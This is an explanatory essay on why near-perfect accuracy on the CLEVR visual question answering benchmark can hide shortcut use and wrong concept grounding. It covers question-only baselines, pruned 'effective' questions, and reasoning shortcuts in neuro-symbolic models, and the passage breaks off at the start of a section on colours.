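# Why high accuracy on the CLEVR question-answering benchmark can hide wrong visual grounding

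## How CLEVR was built and what its accuracy score measures

CLEVR is a benchmark for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering written questions about images. Its images are computer renderings of simple solid shapes. A program generated its questions, which range from "How many red things are there?" to chains of comparisons more than forty words long. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) presented the benchmark as a diagnostic test that would show which kinds of reasoning a model can and cannot do. By 2018 the best models answered between 97.7 and 99.8 per cent of the questions correctly, more than people do on the same test.

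A score that high does not show that a model finds the objects a question mentions, recognises their properties and works out how they relate, although a particular model may well do all of this. This is because of how the questions were made and what the score counts.

### The worry behind the benchmark

Earlier VQA datasets had regularities that a model could exploit. People tend to ask "What covers the ground?" about pictures with snow in them, so a model that answers "snow" will usually be right, whether or not it uses the picture. Johnson and colleagues compared such models to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. CLEVR, short for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning, is pronounced "clever" in tribute to the horse.

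A shortcut here means a way of getting the right answer without the reasoning the question's designers intended. The two complaints about the older datasets were that they allowed shortcuts and that failures on them were hard to interpret. A wrong answer about a photograph might come from poor recognition, poor reasoning or missing common sense. CLEVR's designers therefore made the shapes easy to recognise, put everything needed for the answer into the image so that outside knowledge could not help, and kept a complete machine-readable record of every scene and question.

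### Scenes and programs

Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", in one of eight colours, which gives 96 possible combinations. The generator picks objects and positions at random, but no two objects may intersect and each must be at least partly visible. It also leaves a small margin between the objects' centres in the image so that "left" and "right" are unambiguous, and shifts the lights and camera slightly from scene to scene.

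CLEVR uses four spatial relations between objects: left, right, behind and in front. Everyday use of these words depends on viewpoint and context, and the designers found it difficult to generate questions that matched that use, so they chose an unambiguous rule instead. The rule is based on *b*, the camera's viewing direction projected onto the ground. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the ground positions of two objects, A is behind B exactly when (*p*(A) − *p*(B)) · *b* > 0, that is, when A lies further along *b*. The other three relations are defined similarly. Distance doesn't matter, so "right of the sphere" covers everything on that side of it. A model that has learned CLEVR's "right of" has therefore learned a somewhat cruder relation than the English phrase expresses.

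Each scene is recorded as a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and positions, and the spatial relations between them. The graph contains all the information needed to answer questions about the image. Johnson and colleagues note that it could replace the vision component of a VQA system, giving the system "perfect sight".

Each question also has a functional program, a chain of elementary steps that gives the answer when run on the scene graph. The steps come from a short list. Some filter a set of objects by colour, size, shape or material. Others count a set, check whether it is empty, move from an object to everything on one side of it, look up a property, or compare two values. A small invented scene shows how the steps fit together. Larger numbers in the position columns mean further right and further back.

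| Object | Description | Left to right | Front to back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | large gray metal sphere | 2 | 5 |
| B | small blue rubber sphere | 3 | 1 |
| C | small green rubber cube | 5 | 3 |
| D | small red metal cube | 1 | 2 |
| E | large green metal cylinder | 7 | 6 |

Take the question "What color is the cube to the right of the metal sphere?" Its program, which runs from the innermost bracket outwards, is:

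`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(right, unique(filter_material(metal, filter_shape(sphere, scene()))))))))`

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | filter_shape (sphere) | A, B |
| 3 | filter_material (metal) | A |
| 4 | unique | A, now a single object and no longer a set |
| 5 | relate (right) | B, C, E |
| 6 | filter_shape (cube) | C |
| 7 | unique | C |
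| 8 | query_color | green |

The outermost function determines the question's type, here a query about colour. The question's size is the number of functions in its program, which is eight here and at most 20 in CLEVR.

### How the generator writes a question

CLEVR's questions come from 90 families. Each family has one program template with gaps and, on average, four sentence templates that express the same program in different words. The designers wrote one or two sentences per family and had crowdworkers rephrase them; synonyms for shapes, colours and materials add more variety. One simple family has the sentence "How many <C> <M> things are there?", with gaps for a colour and a material. Filling the colour gap with "red" and leaving the material gap empty produces the question "How many red things are there?" and a program that filters by red and counts.

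To make a question for a given image, the generator chooses a family, fills its gaps, runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer, and picks one of the sentences. Filling the gaps is the hard part because most fillings produce bad questions.

Some fillings are ill-posed. If the invented scene had a second cube to the right of sphere A, "the cube to the right of the metal sphere" would not identify a single cube. The program catches this because `unique` raises an error on any set that does not have exactly one member. Other fillings are degenerate, meaning that the question looks complicated but part of it is unnecessary. If the red cube D were removed, only one cube would remain, and "What color is the cube?" would be enough without mentioning the sphere. The generator rejects both kinds.

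Trying every way to fill a template's gaps is impractical. A phrase that picks out an object can specify a size, colour, material and shape, any of which may be left out, so there are 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possibilities. Two such phrases joined by a spatial relation allow about 420,000 combinations, and the largest templates have 19 gaps. The generator therefore fills one gap at a time in a depth-first search, checking the scene graph as it goes. If a scene has no spheres, it skips the whole branch of questions about things beside a sphere.

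The last stage of question generation makes it harder to guess answers without looking at the image. Within each question family, the generator uses rejection sampling, discarding some candidate questions so that the possible answers occur about equally often. Balancing by family makes sense because questions in a family share their wording, which is all a model that ignores the image can use. Counting questions are balanced only approximately, because scenes contain at most ten objects and the questions ask about subsets of them, so high counts are rare.

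The finished dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct.

| Split | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 70,000 | 699,989 |
| Validation | 15,000 | 149,991 |
| Test | 15,000 | 149,988 |

These figures come from the paper. The dataset's web page, *CLEVR* (2017), gives 14,988 test questions, which is most likely missing a digit, because the three splits add up to the stated total only if the number is 149,988. Of the distinct test questions, 17,335 also appear in the training set, though with other images. According to the page's download list, scene graphs and programs are public only for the training and validation images, so checks that need the true objects or the true steps have to use the validation set or newly rendered scenes.

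### The models and their scores

The models that brought CLEVR close to its ceiling differ mainly in how much of the program's structure their designers built in.

End-to-end models learn from images, questions and answers alone. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used the question to adjust the image processing. One network turns the question into two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map *F* of the image network. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place. The model then replaces *F* with γ*F* + β, which can amplify some patterns and switch others off depending on the question. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, kept the end-to-end training but divided the computation into steps. At each step their network, MAC, selects some words of the question, uses them to weight the cells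 of a 14-by-14 grid over the image, and adds what it retrieves to a running memory. This grid of weights is called an attention map, and people can inspect it.

Module networks follow the structure of a question's program, combining small neural networks, one for each step, into a larger network for that question. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, trained one network to translate questions into programs and a set of modules to execute them. In this model, known as IEP, all modules have much the same generic design and pass each other large sets of features. The architecture doesn't require the module for "red" to find red things, so it does this only if it learns to in training. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, restricted what modules can pass on. In their model, TbD, a module that locates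 objects can output only a single attention map, which the next module has to use. Both models learned from the programs supplied with CLEVR. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, made those programs optional. Their model, Stack-NMN, runs every module at every step and averages the outputs with learned weights, so it can learn a sequence of steps from the answers alone.

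Neuro-symbolic models use neural networks to recognise the objects and parse the question, then compute the answer with explicit logical operations. In NS-VQA, from *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018), one component reconstructs the list of objects with their properties and coordinates, another writes a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the list. NS-CL, from *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), learns what words like "cube" and "red" mean from questions and answers. It represents each object's shape and each shape word as vectors in the same space, and uses the closeness of the two vectors as the probability that the word applies to the object.

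| Model | Family | CLEVR accuracy | Training labels beyond the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | end-to-end | 97.7% | none |
| MAC | end-to-end | 98.9% | none |
| IEP | module network | 96.9% | about 700,000 programs |
| TbD | module network | 99.1% | about 700,000 programs |
| Stack-NMN | module network | 96.5% (93.0% without program layouts) | program layouts |
| NS-CL | neuro-symbolic | 99.2% | object outlines as boxes in 4,000 images |
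| NS-VQA | neuro-symbolic | 99.8% | 270 programs; object annotations in 4,000 images |

Differences in the decimals mean little, because some of these figures come from the validation set and others from the test set, and TbD's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.07 points when Mascharka and colleagues trained it five times. The last column is more informative about what a model has learned. Mao and colleagues describe NS-CL as needing no extra labels, which is true for the meanings of words. However, its object detector had already been trained on images with a box around every object, so NS-CL never had to infer object locations from answers.

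To measure human accuracy on CLEVR, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, answered 5,500 random test questions. The majority answer of three workers per question was correct 92.6% of the time. Accuracy was 95% on the colour of an object, 86.7% on counting, and only 79% on whether two groups have the same number of objects. The errors are concentrated in questions that require counting, which looks more like carelessness on a tedious task than difficulty seeing the objects. A model score above 92.6% therefore shows little more than that the model was more reliable than a majority vote of three crowdworkers.

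General vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of images and text, can be tested on CLEVR without being trained on it. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) reports 90.25% accuracy for one of them, InternVL2.5, with 98.6% on comparing two objects' properties but 74.6% on counting. The paper's own system has a language model write a Python program for each question and uses InternVL2.5 only for elementary judgements, such as whether a given object is blue. This raised accuracy to 87.1% on counting and 92.65% overall, but lowered it to 91.9% on property comparisons. ViperGPT, an earlier system that also writes programs, scored 36.05%. Models trained on CLEVR still score higher in these comparisons; *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a neuro-symbolic model, reports 99.7%.

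These figures are for 2025 models and don't show how their 2026 successors would score. They may also be affected by test material leaking from the web into training data, which was not a problem in 2018. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of multimodal benchmarks, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) observe that controls like CLEVR's guard against shortcuts but not against this leakage. CLEVR's validation questions are free to download with their answers, so if outsiders can't examine a model's training data, they can't be sure it was tested "without CLEVR training".

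### What the score counts

Answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the model's final answer matches the correct one. For *N* questions with correct answers *aᵢ* and model answers *âᵢ*,

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*âᵢ* = *aᵢ*],

where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every answer is one of 28 words: yes or no, a number from zero to ten, or one of the fifteen names for sizes, colours, materials and shapes. The scene graph and the program were needed to compute *aᵢ*, and after that they drop out. At 98.9%, a model gets about 1,650 of the test questions wrong. How it arrived at the other 148,000 answers has no bearing on the result.

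Accuracy also doesn't measure grounding, the link between a word, or a variable inside a model, and the object, region or property in the image that it stands for. Researchers use the term in two senses that are easy to confuse. Spatial grounding means that the model uses the image regions that contain the relevant objects. Mascharka and colleagues use this sense when they call a module's output interpretable if it highlights the correct regions of the image. Concept grounding means that the model's internal representation of "red" or "left of" matches the real property or relation. Mao and colleagues tested this by having NS-CL classify individual objects. It was right about 99% of the time on object properties and less often on spatial relations, which CLEVR's questions never ask about directly.

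In the invented scene, either can fail while the answer remains correct. A model that ignores the word "metal" might start from the small rubber sphere B. The only cube to the right of B is still C, so the model would answer green despite using the wrong region. Another model might apply "metal" to large objects. It would pick sphere A because A is the larger of the two, then go on to C and answer green, using the right regions throughout despite having the wrong concept of metal.

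Neither model would get 99% on the whole benchmark if it made these mistakes consistently. Size and material vary independently from scene to scene, so confusing them would change the answers to many of the 150,000 questions. This is a good reason to take accuracy seriously, and some researchers have argued it strongly. Hudson and Manning described CLEVR as requiring its reasoning skills "without allowing any shortcuts around such reasoning". Perez and colleagues found that FiLM bases its answers on areas near the relevant objects, and remarked that its high accuracy suggested this. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on how many questions a model would get wrong because of a given error, which has to be measured. The first CLEVR paper had already begun to investigate this, with tests for shortcuts and for unfamiliar pairings of colour and shape.

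The CLEVR paper also warns that accuracy on the benchmark is "not an end goal in itself", because a system built by hand around the rules of this small world might do very well on it and be useless on real photographs. NS-VQA, which has the highest score in the table, is close to such a system, with its fixed executor and its parser for exactly these objects. Such a system could be perfectly grounded on CLEVR and still fail everywhere else, so this concern is slightly different from the grounding problem, which is about what happens on CLEVR itself.

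On CLEVR, at least one high-scoring design has reached right answers by wrong steps. IEP writes out a program before running it, so researchers can compare that program with the true one. When Yi and colleagues trained IEP with 9,000 annotated programs, it recovered only about half of the true programs and tended to produce long, wrong programs that led to the correct answer. The paper that introduced IEP had reported 88.6% of answers correct with the same number of programs. The two figures come from separate training runs, so the gap between them is only approximate, but run-to-run variation of the size seen in TbD is far too small to explain it.

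## How much of the score can be earned without the intended reasoning

The simplest way to find out how many CLEVR questions a shortcut can answer is to give a model only the shortcut and count its correct answers. One version of this test withholds the image, so the model has only the wording of the question. Another version uses no model. A researcher runs a simplified form of each question's program on the scene graph and counts how often the answer stays the same. Johnson and colleagues ran both tests in the paper that introduced CLEVR, when the best model they tried still scored far below the models of 2018.

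### Answering from the wording alone

The CLEVR paper includes two question-only baselines, which are models that answer without seeing the image. One gives the most frequent training-set answer for the question's type. The other is an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a question word by word) trained only on CLEVR's training questions and answers. Johnson and colleagues ran both again for their paper on IEP and reported exact scores. The table compares these with the scores of IEP and a 2016 attention model, both of which see the image.

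| Question type | Most frequent answer | LSTM, no image | Attention model, 2016 | IEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of an object | 50.1 | 49.9 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Colour of an object | 13.4 | 12.2 | 83.3 | 98.4 |
| Material of an object | 50.8 | 50.8 | 89.8 | 98.1 |
| Shape of an object | 33.5 | 33.2 | 87.6 | 97.3 |
| Do two objects share a property? | 50.2–52.5 | 49.7–52.5 | 49.7–55.5 | 98.4–99.8 |
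| Does such an object exist? | 50.2 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 97.1 |
| How many? | 34.6 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 92.7 |
| Are two numbers equal? | 51.4 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 98.0 |
| Is the first number smaller? | 51.6 | 73.2 | 74.9 | 99.0 |
| Is the first number larger? | 50.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 98.9 |
| All questions | 42.1 | 47.0 | 69.8 | 96.9 |

On questions about the size, material, shape or colour of a single object, the LSTM scores within a percentage point of guessing. Guessing gives 50 per cent for size and for material, which have two options each, 33.3 per cent for the three shapes and 12.5 per cent for the eight colours. The generator balances the answers, and this evidently worked for these questions and for those that compare a property of two objects.

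The wording of existence questions makes their answers slightly predictable. "Yes" and "no" are equally common overall, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that the number of adjectives helps predict the answer. A scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube, so a longer description makes "no" more likely. Balancing answers within question families doesn't prevent this, because templates can have empty slots, so two questions from the same family can have different numbers of adjectives.

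A similar correlation explains why answers are easier to guess in questions that compare two numbers. In "Are there fewer large red metal cubes than spheres?" the first description is longer and so probably fits fewer objects, which makes "yes" a good guess. To use this correlation, a model has to match each description to the right group. One model in the CLEVR paper lost the order of the words in a question because it averaged their vectors. It did no better than chance on these comparisons, even though it was also given the image. Answers to counting questions can be guessed for a simpler reason, which is that high counts are rare and the question generator could not fully correct the imbalance.

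An LSTM that sees only the question scores 47% on CLEVR, about 50 points below the models of 2017 and 2018. This gap is good evidence that those models use the image. A stronger text-only model might find a few more regularities in the wording, but there is little to find in the question types where the answers are balanced and the LSTM scores at chance.

The scores by question type are more useful than the total. The attention model scores 69.8% overall, compared with 47.0% for the network that gets only the question, but most of that gain comes from questions about one object's size, colour, material or shape. The attention model does barely better than chance on questions that compare two objects' properties, and it does worse than the question-only network on questions about whether two numbers are equal.

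A piece of theory explains why CLEVR rewards looking at the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image, both trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The difference in their loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the uncertainty about the answer A given the question Q, minus what remains once the image V is known too. On CLEVR the second term is close to zero, because the scene and the program fix the answer. The first is about 1 bit for a balanced yes/no question and 3 bits for one with eight equally likely colours. A model that ignored the image would therefore pay heavily in training. But the loss is equally satisfied by any use of the image that predicts the answer, including uses that have little to do with the question's intended steps.

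### Steps a question does not need

A model can answer many CLEVR questions correctly while skipping some of the steps or getting them wrong. To measure this, Johnson and colleagues defined the effective question as the shortest pruned version of a question's program that still gives the same answer on the same scene. The question's effective size is the number of functions in that pruned program.

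Their worked example is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene has a small brown cube at the front, a gray cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program has seven functions:

`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))`

The generator accepts this question. There are two cubes, so "the cube" would not identify one of them without the rest of the phrase.

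Pruning starts at the innermost function and works outwards. At each function that takes an object or a set of objects, the procedure replaces everything inside it with `scene`, the set of all objects in the image, and runs the shortened program. The shortened program may no longer pick out a single object, so some functions follow looser rules. `unique` passes on whatever set it receives, `relate` returns everything that has the relation to any member of the set, and `query_color` returns all the colours it finds.

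| What remains of the phrase | Function just removed | Objects whose colour is looked up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cube behind the cylinder | none | large cube | brown |
| the cube behind anything | `filter_shape` (cylinder) | large cube | brown |
| the cube behind anything | inner `unique` | large cube | brown |
| the cube | `relate` (behind) | both cubes | brown |
| anything | `filter_shape` (cube) | both cubes, cylinder | brown and gray |

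The last cut changes the result, so the effective question is "What color is the cube?", which has four functions instead of seven. A model that cannot interpret "behind" would still answer the original question correctly.

The invented scene from the previous section is a similar case. The question "What color is the cube to the right of the metal sphere?" has eight functions, and its answer is green. Without "metal" and "sphere", the program selects a cube to the right of any object. Only the green cube qualifies, because the red cube is the leftmost object. If "right" is also removed, the red cube qualifies too, and the question no longer has a single answer. The effective size is therefore five, and a model can answer correctly without using "metal" or "sphere".

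If a model made occasional mistakes at every step, longer questions should be harder. Johnson and colleagues found that the accuracy of the 2016 models on questions about an object's properties was unrelated to actual question size, but fell for every model as effective size rose. They analysed questions with relations such as "same size as" separately, because these have at most 10 functions. Accuracy on these questions also fell with effective size, but stayed level or even rose with actual size.

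The result would look much the same whether the models skipped the unnecessary steps or attempted every step and sometimes failed, because a mistake in an unnecessary step does not affect the answer. Either way, the length of a question is a poor guide to how much reasoning a correct answer demonstrates. A claim that a model "handles 20-step questions" should come with the questions' effective sizes, meaning the number of steps needed to reach each answer.

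Pruning also covers only shortcuts that omit a step. A model that treats "metal" as "large" replaces one step with another, and no pruned program represents that substitution.

### Looking in one half of the image

The CLEVR paper examined one substitution in detail, which it calls absolute spatial reasoning: a model uses a fixed region of the image instead of the relation between two objects. For example, a question might be about the material of the purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere. If the front half of the image contains only one purple cube, a model can look there and ignore the sphere.

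To find the questions that can be answered with this trick, Johnson and colleagues changed the `relate` function so that it ignores its input object and returns everything in the corresponding half of the image. If the program still gives the original answer, the question fails the test because it requires only absolute spatial reasoning. In the invented scene, with the midline at 4, the right half contains the green cube and the cylinder. The altered program would still find the green cube, so this question would fail this test too.

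Johnson and colleagues then compared scores on chain-structured questions, whose steps follow one another without branching, before and after excluding those that can be answered from objects' absolute positions. After the exclusion, the attention model did significantly worse on questions about properties. On counting questions, no model beat the LSTM that never saw an image, and on existence questions, none beat always guessing the most frequent answer. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models were relying on absolute position and had not learned what the spatial relations mean.

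This is stronger evidence than the result on effective size, because the half-image trick gives the wrong answer to every question left after the exclusion. A model that always used the trick would get all the remaining yes/no questions wrong, whereas a model that had learned the relation would score about the same as before. The remaining questions may also be somewhat harder visually, since they include objects near the middle of the picture. That could explain part of the fall, but hardly scores no better than those of a model that isn't given the image.

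A question-only baseline could not have revealed this fault, because the trick needs the image. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes the general point that a baseline given only one input cannot detect a regularity that spans both. Its experiment used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding one word of the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6% and corrected 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

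### What vision-language models score without the image

*Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, CLEVR questions without the images. The model mostly replied that it needed more information, so the researchers made it choose a one-word answer from a list. It then scored 36.85%, almost the same as their estimate of 36.86% for random guessing. *Aligning Text, Images, and 3D Structure Token-by-Token* (2025) separately estimates 35.9% for guessing and 43.0% for always choosing the most common answer to that type of question.

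GPT-3.5 scored about 10 points lower than the LSTM, a far smaller network that had learned from CLEVR's training questions which answers tend to go with which wordings. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of such training. They split a benchmark's test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. On two benchmarks that generate questions from templates, as CLEVR does, the trained model scored 17.9 and 13.1 points higher than the same model without training. Training added almost nothing on MMMU, a collection of college-level exam questions, where success without the image came mostly from general knowledge. GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image.

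World knowledge helps little with questions about randomly placed coloured shapes, so the risk in CLEVR is that models learn patterns in the question templates. Brown and colleagues found that training a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates as a template-based benchmark raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the gain therefore did not require the video. CLEVR is less affected. A text-only model gains about 10 points from learning its templates, while a model that also learns from the images gains about 60.

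The no-image results from 2025 and 2026 are for benchmarks other than CLEVR, and they vary widely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy was 57 to 94% with the image and 49 to 60% without it, so most of the difference between good and bad models on that benchmark comes from how they use the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six open models fell to between 1 and 9% without the image. On its easiest questions, accuracy fell from 40 to 69% with the image to 5 to 9% without it, which confirmed that the models relied on the image to answer those questions.

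Comparing a model's answers on real and blank images can also show whether it uses the image for a particular relation. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites an earlier study that made this comparison for 14 models. Every capable model used the image for left and right but relied largely on prior expectations for above and below. CLEVR has no vertical relations, but its "behind" and "in front" are depth relations. For depth, the earlier study found that the models' internal states contained the information, but the models applied it the wrong way round.

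Several of these numbers need correcting before anyone compares them. A model that guesses keeps some of its accuracy without using any shortcut, especially on yes/no questions. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) removes this with a chance-corrected ratio,

ρ = (*a*_blind − *c*) / (*a*_image − *c*),

where *a*_blind and *a*_image are the accuracies without and with the image and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. Two benchmarks with nearly equal raw ratios, 0.83 and 0.85, came out at 0.27 and 0.66 after the correction. GPT-5.1's results on MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images in the study by Asadi and colleagues, give a raw ratio of 0.71 and a corrected one of 0.57. For CLEVR, using the LSTM as the blind model and IEP as the sighted one, the raw ratio is 0.49 and the corrected one 0.18.

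Refusals distort the result in the other direction, by lowering the score. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) tested several models on spatial questions with no image. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 7.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash often declined to guess, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how it uses images. Across 28 models in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), however, only 9.2% of replies pointed out that a necessary image was missing.

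The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. In the second case, it behaved as if it could see an image. They infer that tests using the usual instruction to guess underestimate how much a model can get from the text. They hypothesize that the model has two distinct ways of operating, but the practical advice to remove the image without telling the model doesn't depend on that explanation.

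### Running the check on CLEVR today

The tests above combine into a procedure for anyone who has to judge a new CLEVR score:

1. Use the validation questions, whose scene graphs and programs are public. For each question type, work out the score for random guessing and for the most frequent answer.
2. Compare a model that trained on CLEVR with a text-only model that did the same. The LSTM's 47.0% will do as a first figure. For a model without CLEVR training the floor is nearer 36%, but use the higher one if its training data are secret.
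3. Run the model itself without the image, keeping the normal prompt, and repeat the run with an instruction to guess. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
4. Run every program twice more, once with pruning and once with the half-image version of `relate`. Set aside the questions that either shortcut answers. If too few are left, group the questions by effective size instead.
5. Report accuracy on the remaining questions by type, with the number of questions in each, and run the question-only baselines again on this smaller set.

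Step 5 is necessary because removing questions disturbs the balance of answers. If most of the remaining existence questions had the answer "no", a model could score well by always answering "no". On a balanced set of 300 yes/no questions in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), most models scored about 50% without the image, usually by answering "no" every time. Their accuracy looked like random guessing, and only the separate figures for "yes" and "no" showed that they were repeating one answer.

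Step 4 relies on programs because filtering by what models get right has a serious drawback on CLEVR. Asadi and colleagues propose such a filter, B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It cut three benchmarks to about a quarter of their size and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. But it also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Three models guessing independently would eliminate about half of a set of five-option questions, and seven-eighths of a set of yes/no questions, even if the wording contained no clues to the answers. The remaining questions are those on which guessing failed, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random answers. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models that took part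 in the filtering. CLEVR has so many yes/no questions that even that comparison would rest on a small, unrepresentative set.

### When a shortcut is available but unused

The results so far measure how much a model could score by using a shortcut, but a model with a shortcut available may still use the intended reasoning. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this for natural language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a model could label correctly from part of the input, then edited the rest so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input were able to adjust their predictions to the edit, even though the unedited part still pointed to the old label. They argue that a successful partial-input baseline is not enough to conclude that models fail to use the whole input.

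The objection is right, but it doesn't settle the matter for every model. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) examined the same question on more tasks and found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. Whether a particular model does so can be tested on cases where the shortcut and the correct answer disagree. On CLEVR, one can create such cases by editing the scene, or use the questions where the half-image trick already fails. The 2016 models did badly on those questions, which is evidence that they used the shortcut as well as that it was available.

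For the later models, simple arithmetic on the score goes a long way. Suppose a shortcut gives the wrong answer on a share *s* of all questions, and a model gets a share *e* of all questions wrong. Even if all its errors fall among those where the shortcut fails, its accuracy there is at least

1 − *e*/*s*.

MAC, at 98.9% accuracy, has *e* = 0.011. If the half-image trick fails on 20% of questions, MAC must answer at least 94.5% of those correctly. This minimum drops to 78% if the trick fails on 5% of questions. If it fails on 2%, the minimum is 45%, which is too low to be of much use. Running the altered programs gives *s*, the share of questions on which the trick fails, exactly and without access to the model.

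If a shortcut fails on more than 1.1% of the questions, a model that scores 98.9% cannot be using it on every question. CLEVR places its objects at random, so the half-image trick and guessing from the length of a description very probably both fail far more often than that. The high scores of 2018 are evidence against the faults that Johnson and colleagues found in 2016, but much weaker evidence against a shortcut that rarely fails, or one that a model uses only where it works.

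## Why correct answers do not settle what a model's concepts mean

The minimum accuracy 1 − *e*/*s* is useful only for a shortcut that gives wrong answers on some share *s* of the questions. Some wrong groundings never produce a wrong answer, so *s* is zero and even a score of 100% is no evidence against them. They exist when a model's internal concepts could have several meanings without changing any answer. Balancing the answers does not help, because each of those meanings gives the correct answer to every question.

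Most of the theory concerns neuro-symbolic models, such as NS-VQA and NS-CL. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a model predicts accurately and obeys its logical rules but grounds the concepts incorrectly. This is narrower than the shortcuts discussed so far, because the model carries out every step of the logic but applies it to the wrong concepts.

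### Adding digits, and telling odd from even

In the standard example, a network reads a handwritten digit from each of two images and passes the two digits to a program that adds them. Its only training signal is whether the sum was right. Suppose there are just two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5.

| Digit in the image | 4 | 5 | Sum | 3 | 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
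| Correct reading | 4 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The network in the last row misreads all four digits but gets both sums right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 different readings fit the data, and only one is correct.

More examples solve the problem in this case. If the training set also includes two 5s with the sum 10, the network has to read a 5 as 5, and the first example then determines the value of the 4. Another example, with a 5 and a 3 that sum to 8, determines the value of the 3, which in turn determines the value of the 2.

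With a different question, no amount of data is enough to rule out wrong concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. The model could read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. A 7 and a 4 would become 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, just as 7 + 4 is, and the same works for every possible pair. A network that reads both images in the same way always answers correctly if it keeps or reverses the parity of every digit. That leaves 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 ways to read the ten digits, again with only one correct.

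The formal definition needs three symbols. Let *g* stand for the true concepts in an image, such as its two digits, and β for the rule that turns concepts into an answer. Let α be the mapping from the true concepts to the ones the model reports. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if the network is able to learn it, if it differs from the identity (the mapping that leaves everything as it is), and if

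β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of learnable mappings that satisfy this equation, minus one for the identity. It depends on the rule, the combinations of concepts in the training data, the mappings the network's architecture can express, and whether training rewards anything besides correct answers. This count assumes that an image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. CLEVR satisfies both assumptions almost by construction.

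A model won't necessarily learn a shortcut just because it could, but one experiment suggests that training can't be relied on to favour the correct concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts. In one task, the model is given four images, each of a 0 or a 1, and has to determine whether the number of 1s is odd. Over five training runs, DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, answered an average of 99% of the questions correctly but identified only 51% of the digits correctly, about the same as random guessing.

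### Forty thousand ways to name eight colours

The same definition applies to CLEVR's own questions. The argument that follows is an inference from the theory and not a published result.

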